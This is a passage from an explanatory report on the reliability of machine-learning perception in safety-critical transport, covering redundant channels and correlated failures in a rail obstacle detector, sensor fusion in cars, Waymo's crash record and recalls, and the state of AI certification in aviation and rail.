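Safeguards on a single component can overlap, just as redundant channels can. In the runway test by Dario and colleagues, each of the three monitors caught about a fifth of the network's errors. If their detections had been independent, the three together would have left an undetected error in 10.0 percent of images. The measured figure was 10.5 percent, so multiplying their individual results was almost correct. However, these monitors were weak, and their rejections were only slightly better than chance.

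Stronger safeguards probably overlap more, because many of them rely on the same signs of uncertainty. Suppose a component fails once in 100 demands, and a confidence threshold and a monitor each catch 90 percent of the failures. If the two were independent, one failure in 10,000 demands would remain. But if 5 percent of the failures are confident errors on familiar-looking inputs, and neither safeguard can detect them, at least five failures in 10,000 demands remain. A third safeguard with the same weakness would miss those failures too.

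### An obstacle detector for freight trains

*Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska, 2023) is one of the most explicit attempts to reach a strict target through redundancy. It calculates the failure rate of a camera system for freight trains that run without staff at up to 120 kilometres an hour. The dangerous failure is a report of "no obstacle" when there is one. The paper sets the tolerable rate of this failure at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which corresponds to SIL 3, on the grounds that a freight train collision endangers fewer people than a passenger train collision.

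The design works as follows:

1. One module contains two channels, each with its own camera, processor board and power supply. One channel uses conventional image processing and the other a neural network.
2. A voter in the module reports an obstacle if either channel does. If both report one at different distances, the voter uses the shorter distance. If the channels keep disagreeing, it also reports a fault.
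3. The complete system has three such modules, with differently trained networks and different image-processing software. A second voter brakes the train as soon as the three modules disagree.

A collision can therefore happen only if all six channels miss the obstacle, or if other parts fail. The researchers modelled the sensing, recognition, communication and voting steps as a Markov chain, in which the system moves between states at given rates. They found that sensor and voter faults hardly affected the result, so a module's failure probability is practically the product of its channels' error probabilities.

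From published results, Gleirscher and colleagues concluded that neither kind of channel currently overlooks fewer than 2 percent of obstacles. Their example assumes 4 percent for each. A module then fails with probability 0.04², or 0.0016. The train meets an obstacle, or receives degraded images, twice in 24 hours, so the hazard rate of the complete system is

(2/24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

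This is about 300 times better than the target. The paper gives about 6 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for a single module, but its own inputs yield 1.3 × 10⁻⁴. The error does not affect the result for three modules.

The researchers also propose a statistical test for the neural network. The test groups the images that the network recognises as obstacles into classes, so that any two images in a class are connected by a continuous path along which the network's output stays the same. Testers draw random images of obstacles until every class has appeared, and repeat this many times to learn how many draws it usually takes. They then assume that the network overlooks another class of obstacles, and calculate how many further draws would almost certainly include an image from that class. If none appears, they conclude with the chosen confidence that no such class exists.

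The classes show whether the test images have covered everything the network has learned to recognise, but the demonstration limit still applies. By the 3/n rule, n random images can rule out only overlooked kinds of obstacle that are more common than about 3/n. This matters little here, because each channel needs an error probability of only 4 percent, which 75 images without a miss would be enough to show.

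The problem is the assumption that all six channels fail independently. Suppose that one obstacle in ten is hard to see, and that each channel independently misses 40 percent of these and none of the others. Each channel still has an error probability of 4 percent, but the probability that all six fail together is now 0.1 × 0.4⁶. This raises the hazard rate to 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is 100,000 times the published figure and 340 times the target.

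The design handles shared causes of failure, such as fog, snow and sandstorms, by relying on the cameras to detect that their images are useless, after which the train stops. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a second test for the remaining dependence between the channels. An algorithm identifies the pixels essential to each channel's decision, and a standard statistical test checks whether the two sets are related. If they are, the developers retrain the network or change its structure.

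This test measures the wrong kind of dependence. Two good detectors should both base their decisions on the pixels that show the obstacle, so they could fail the test because they work correctly. Two channels that use different parts of an image may still both overlook a dark object against a dark background. A direct test would count joint failures. At two demands a day, the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows a failure probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ per demand, and showing this takes about 2.5 million obstacles without a joint failure. The paper proposes its two tests but does not carry them out, so its failure rate is calculated from stated assumptions and has not been demonstrated.

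Certification is another obstacle. The railway standard EN 50129 accepts redundancy as protection only against random hardware faults, not against errors that a network has learned. The researchers therefore turn to ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products that accounts for such errors but sets no numerical limits for safety integrity levels.

In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a longer report from the Bremen group, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) confine learned components to perception so that developers can certify the rest of the train's control system by conventional means. They consider freight and metro trains certifiable on this basis, but not high-speed passenger trains, because existing obstacle detection is reliable enough only up to 120 kilometres an hour. They expect radar and lidar to reduce the hazard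 rate further.

Railway engineers also disagree about the target. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* (Thomas and Conrad, 2025) reports proposals from SIL 1 to SIL 3. The German research project safe.trAIn considers a failure probability of 1 percent per demand appropriate. At two demands a day, that is about 8 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, more than 8,000 times the rate that the Bremen calculation allows. One reason for a less strict target is that human drivers often cannot stop in time. A 2024 study cited in the paper found that drivers can avoid only 30 percent of collisions with obstacles, even in good visibility. With a target of 1 percent, three channels would be enough in the example with hard obstacles, since all three would fail together on 0.64 percent of demands.

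### Different sensors in cars

Carmakers commonly combine cameras with radar and lidar, whose weaknesses differ because they measure different physical properties. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from Mobileye, uses this to argue for a large reduction in testing. The paper assumes that the joint failure probability of any two sensing subsystems is at most

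c · p_A · p_B

where c is a constant that allows for some dependence. If three subsystems vote by majority and each fails with probability p, the system fails with a probability of at most 3cp². With c = 1, a p of 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ is enough for 10⁻⁹. Developers could then test each subsystem separately on the order of 100,000 times, instead of testing the whole system a billion times.

The saving depends on c. If 1 percent of each subsystem's failures coincide with a failure of another, c is about 550, and the limit on the system's failure probability rises to 5 × 10⁻⁷. Testing the subsystems separately provides no information about c, because c depends on how often they fail together.

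Physical differences between sensors are a good reason to expect a small c, but they do not rule out every shared cause of failure. *Obstacle Detection at Level Crossings under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2026), a survey of railway sensors, reports that sensor performance can vary considerably with the weather and the kind of object. Heavy snow can impair several sensors at once. Development may also introduce a shared cause. If one earlier model labelled the training data for both a camera network and a lidar network, as happened with most of Waymo's training data, both networks may learn to miss the objects that model missed.

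A network that combines camera and lidar data into one answer is a single channel, because an error in its weights affects all its outputs. Such a network can be more accurate than either sensor alone, but designers cannot calculate its failure probability by multiplying separate probabilities for the camera and lidar. According to the National Academies, a typical self-driving car has eight separate vision components, and developers may also use machine learning for the module that merges their outputs.

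### Guarding a learned component with a conventional one

Designers can avoid the question of independence if one channel meets the target without help. Two channels can never fail together more often than the more reliable one fails alone:

P(A and B fail) ≤ the smaller of p_A and p_B

This limit holds for any correlation. In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband, of the railway supplier Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the testing company TÜV Rheinland, base their recommendation on a conventional guard of this kind. They say AI can be used without an extensive safety assessment of the model if either its errors have no critical consequences or a simple conventional system with the required SIL checks all the AI's dangerous decisions and blocks those that would cause harm. In the second case, safety depends entirely on the guard, so the learned component can have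 any failure rate.

A guard may justify a stronger claim if it is simple enough to be free of faults. Littlewood and Rushby showed in 2012 that the failure probability of such a pair is at most

p_A · P(B is imperfect)

where p_A is the failure probability of the complex channel and the second factor is the probability that the simple channel B contains any fault at all. For example, if a learned component fails once in 100 demands and assessors put the probability of a fault in the guard at one in 1,000, the pair fails at most once in 100,000 demands. The channels need not fail independently, because a perfect guard never fails, however difficult the input is. The assessors still have to justify both numbers, and a fault here includes any dangerous situation that the guard's specification leaves out. Hardware failures need a separate calculation.

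*Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) similarly recommends placing as little trust as possible in learned components and surrounding them with several layers of simpler systems, some of them conventional and highly assured. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that many guards must themselves perceive the surroundings, which usually requires machine learning.

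Whether a simple guard exists depends largely on the kind of error. If the danger is a wrong action, the guard only has to compare a command with a limit. Braband and Schäbe's examples of systems that need a SIL include a robot that gives medicine to patients, and a guard on that robot could refuse any dose above the prescribed maximum. A train's control system can similarly enforce a speed limit regardless of a learned component's output. Thomas and Conrad also suggest checking a learned component against maps, satellite positions and distance measured at the wheels, which can reveal that a train's location or route has been wrongly identified.

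A safeguard against missed objects has to detect those objects independently. A simple sensor can do this where any obstacle is a reason to stop, as with a laser on a slow robot or a light beam across a level crossing. A car on an open road cannot stop for every obstacle and has to tell a plastic bag from a rock, so its safeguard has to be another learned model.

The National Academies recommend that every learned component have its own novelty detector, which developers would test on kinds of objects deliberately left out of training. The detector's estimated error rate is valid only if those objects are representative of the new ones that appear in service, and the committee points out that nobody can check this before the system is in use.

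## Failure rates of systems in service

Calculations for redundant channels depend on assumptions about how often the channels fail together. These assumptions are unnecessary when using the accident record of a complete system, which includes every joint failure that led to harm. Driverless taxis now have a long enough public record to use in this way. At city speeds, Waymo's cars have had about one crash with a serious injury every four or five million hours, although perception models of the kind they use make mistakes far more often.

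### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares their crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. The table gives its rates per million miles, with crash counts and 95 percent intervals calculated from its published figures.

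| Outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | 95% interval | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 | 0.21 | 95% |

The human crash rates come from police records and traffic counts for passenger vehicles in those areas, excluding freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because crashes are more frequent in dense districts. It cannot adjust for the time of day, since the traffic counts are annual averages. Both the human and Waymo rates include all crashed vehicles, regardless of fault. The methods come from peer-reviewed papers, one of which covered the first 56.7 million miles.

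Waymo raises the human rate in the first row to account for the 32 percent of injury crashes that US regulators estimate go unreported. This correction favours Waymo. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74 percent. The other two rows have no such correction, although human drivers probably under-report those crashes too.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, has checked the comparison by another method. For the preprint *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes of automated cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each one. They found 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68 percent lower (95 percent interval 60 to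 75 percent). For crashes with injuries, the rates were 0.28 for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers, a reduction of 81 percent.

Both these injury rates are less than half of Waymo's own figures, mainly because the researchers left out the most minor complaints and did not correct for unreported human crashes. But the reduction relative to human drivers is almost the same as in Waymo's figures, so the ratio of driverless to human rates is better established than either rate.

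The result varies by city. In San Francisco, Waymo's rate of reportable crashes was only 35 percent below the human rate, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may be the reason. Reporting should matter less for injury crashes, and Waymo's rate of those in San Francisco was 76 percent below the human rate.

Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. In Teoh and colleagues' sample, 31 of the 64 cars had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) analyses federal crash reports from all operators and attributes about 42 percent of the gap in severity to occupancy. Severity here means the share of crashes that injure someone, so the effect on injury crashes per mile is smaller. If the empty cars in Teoh and colleagues' sample had been in injury crashes as often as the occupied ones, their sample's injury rate would have been about 40 percent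 higher, and human drivers would still have had nearly four times as many injury crashes per mile. Airbags also deploy in empty cars, and Waymo reports the same reduction in airbag deployments as in injuries.

The average crash rate of human drivers is a modest standard. Teoh and colleagues point out that the average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that a system with a lower crash rate is not necessarily safe.

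The record also comes from a single company, because other operators publish little or no mileage. Cruise had 41 reportable crashes in driverless operation, nearly all in 2023, but without its mileage outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate. It stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Waymo's figures show what one developer has achieved, which may be much better than is typical.

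### Deaths

Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately because, it says, it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. A rough calculation supports this. In Teoh and colleagues' data, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven.

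The three crashes in the bottom row of the table include any fatal ones, so Waymo's cars had between zero and three fatal crashes in that count. If six fatal crashes were expected, chance alone would produce one or none less than 2 percent of the time, but three or fewer 15 percent of the time. So only a count of zero or one would be good evidence that the cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Even that evidence would be provisional, because Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has the police report.

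### One defect in thousands of cars

Cars that run the same software repeat each other's mistakes. In 2025, Austin's school district documented 19 cases of Waymo's cars illegally passing stopped school buses, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). In one case, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

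Waymo finished installing a software fix in November 2025 and filed a recall the next month. A year later, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the school bus safety violations it knew of had happened after the fix. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo told Reuters that it had improved the cars' behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

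Other recalls followed the same pattern:

- In May 2026, Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow down for a flooded road but not stop. Regulators estimated that every one of them had the defect, as Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) reports.
- In June, it recalled 3,871 cars that could drive into closed construction zones on freeways. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Over A Dangerous Driving Glitch* (2026) counts 13 such incidents, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco.
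- In November, California barred the cars from its freeways after further entries into construction zones. Waymo halted freeway driving throughout the country and issued two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where an officer directs traffic. It had no remedy yet for the closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026).

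Few of these failures show up in the crash rates. Waymo reported no injuries from the school bus violations and no collisions in the closed freeway lanes, and its comparison leaves out freeways. A car that drives past a stopped school bus counts in the statistics only if it hits someone, so the crash rate can be low even when every car has a dangerous defect.

To calculate a failure probability per demand from the violations, an engineer would also need to know how many stopped buses the cars met. If the Austin cars met 10,000, the 19 violations would give a failure probability of about 2 × 10⁻³, near the safer end of the SIL 2 range. Waymo's published crash rates are averages over all its software versions, so they may not hold for the current one. Waymo pools the miles because dividing them by version would leave too few crashes for a comparison.

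### From miles to hours

Safety targets for continuous functions are set in failures per hour, so comparing them with crash rates per mile requires an average speed. Waymo does not publish one with its crash data. At an assumed average of 20 miles an hour, including stops at lights, the 271.3 million miles took about 13.6 million hours. An average of 10 miles an hour would halve the hourly rates below, and an average of 30 would raise them by half, but neither would change the comparison much.

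The table sets the results beside aviation's objectives for roughly similar harm. The human rate for fatal crashes comes from Teoh and colleagues' data.

| Outcome | Waymo, per hour | Human drivers, per hour | Aviation objective, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁵ (major) |
| Serious injury or death | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ (hazardous) |
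| Death | not established | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ (hazardous), 10⁻⁹ (multiple deaths) |

Waymo's rate of serious crashes is about twice the limit for a hazardous failure. That estimate is based on three crashes, and its 95 percent interval runs from 5 × 10⁻⁸ to 6 × 10⁻⁷, so the true rate could be above or below the limit. The rate for human drivers is about 40 times the limit.

The comparison with aviation is inexact. Aviation's objective applies to each failure condition separately, and an aircraft has many, so the permitted total is higher than the table suggests. The objective also covers only failures of the aircraft's own systems, whereas the crash rate includes collisions that other drivers caused. A crash that kills one person counts as a hazardous failure on aviation's scale, so comparing driverless cars with 10⁻⁹ overstates the difference in most cases.

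Waymo's record is far too short to show whether its cars meet the catastrophic limit. Even if they had driven the same 13.6 million hours without a serious crash, the 3/n rule would show only that their rate of serious crashes was below about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

### Why a crash rate is not a component's failure rate

If a car's perception system processed ten images a second and made an error in 1 percent of them, it would get nearly five billion images wrong in 13.6 million hours, or about 1.6 billion for each serious crash. At an error rate of 0.1 percent, it would get about 160 million wrong for each serious crash. The crash record is compatible with both rates, so nobody can infer the system's error rate from it.

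Most errors on single images have no consequences because something else compensates for them. The system may detect a pedestrian in the next image that it missed in the last, or the lidar may detect an object that the camera system missed. The planning software keeps a distance that allows for some error, and other drivers brake or swerve when the car behaves unexpectedly. These safeguards are less effective against an error that persists as the car approaches or one that affects all the sensors.

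Automated vehicles can also crash when their perception is perfect. *TeraSim* (2025) tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving program, in simulated traffic and gave it the exact position of every nearby object and the state of every traffic light. The program still crashed 4.16 × 10⁻³ times per mile, which the paper puts at about 2,000 times the rate of an average human driver.

Some of Waymo's failures happened after the car had detected the hazard. In the flooded-road recall, the cars detected the water and slowed but did not stop. According to Reuters, the defect behind the school bus violations could make a car pass a bus after first slowing or stopping for it, which suggests a wrong decision more than a missed object. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle. Waymo says the car detected the child immediately and slowed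 from 17 to under 6 miles an hour before the impact, but federal investigators have not finished their work.

Other road users cause many of the remaining crashes. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was or may have been the main contributor in ten of the 64 crashes in their sample. That is 0.2 per million miles, or about 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour at 20 miles an hour. In Jang's study of rear-end crashes severe enough to cause a significant injury, a tow or an airbag deployment, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

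The evidence suggests that the imbalance is not mainly due to driverless cars braking abruptly and getting hit more often as a result. Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often per mile than they did human-driven ones, although the interval just includes no difference. Front-to-rear collisions account for 88 of the 183 injury crashes in Waymo's data. If another vehicle drove into the Waymo car in most of these, better perception would prevent few of them, and the crash rate would level off at a value that depends little on the detector.

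### Learned functions in aviation and rail

Waymo put its cars into service on the basis of its own safety case, and evidence on their crash rates came later. Aviation regulators require such evidence before a system enters service, so there is no comparable service record for learned components in safety-critical functions on aircraft.

The leading candidate for a first approval has been a system that finds other aircraft in camera images and alerts the pilot, made by the Swiss company Daedalean. The company applied to the FAA and EASA together for approval at development assurance level C, which corresponds to major failure conditions and an objective of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. By June 2025, the regulators had completed two of four audits, and the aviation news service AIN (2025) reported that Daedalean expected certification by the end of the year.

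AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote in October 2025 that no safety-critical AI technology had been certified for civil aviation. This was probably still true in late 2026. The defence company Destinus (2026) bought Daedalean in January and described its technology as "certified" in the press release, but did not name any approval. In July, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* still treated AI's move from supporting operations to safety-critical roles as a future step.

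No learned component is known to have approval for the most critical functions, and the most advanced application aimed two levels below them. Regulators also ask for evidence other than a crash rate. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics, they assess the training data and validation methods as well as the software. Developers must establish the model's limits, identify when its confidence drops, and show that those limits do not create unacceptable risks. The FAA prefers to develop its requirements one application at a time, according to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) finds that the FAA's and EASA's policies and verification methods still differ.

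The figures for rail come from designs and proposed targets, not from a service record. The hazard rate of the Bremen obstacle detector is calculated, and the 1 percent target from safe.trAIn comes from a research project. Neither figure amounts to an approval or shows how often a learned component fails on a working railway.

### Better engineering or an easier target

Waymo's record can be read as showing that engineering around the component can close the gap without a better component. The best detector in the company's scaling study scored 78.3 out of 100 on a public benchmark, before training on human-labelled data, yet serious crashes occur at a rate of only 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. Much of that low rate must be due to something other than the accuracy of single detections. The cars combine three kinds of sensor with detailed maps and many successive images, they drive slowly, and they can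 usually stop.

The record does not show how much each of these contributes, because nobody has published crash rates for the same cars without them. Waymo also retrained its models during the years it drove those miles, so better perception may explain part of the result.

The opposing view is that the cars succeed because their task is easier than those for which safety engineers set the strictest limits. The cars are compared with human drivers, who have serious crashes about 40 times as often as aviation allows for a single hazardous failure. The cars operate in cities with little snow, on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) also raise the limitation to mapped urban roads. In unusual situations, a car can request information from remote staff, so its crash rate reflects the performance of the car and the staff together.

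Remote help could greatly reduce the rate of serious crashes. To take invented numbers, suppose that a car requests help once every ten hours and that one request in 1,000 would otherwise have ended in a serious crash. The rate without help would then be 10⁻⁴ per hour, about 450 times the measured rate. Waymo could show how much remote help matters by publishing how often its cars request it and what they would have done without a response.

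The freeway recalls support the view that the restricted domain matters. Waymo had to withdraw its cars from freeways twice in 2026, despite using the same sensors and having years of experience. Speeds are higher there, and stopping is harder to use as a fallback. The recalls do not refute the case for engineering, since Waymo may solve the problem as it solved others on city streets. However, the rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour applies to those streets and cannot be assumed for a faster road, let alone for an aircraft that has no safe way to stop.
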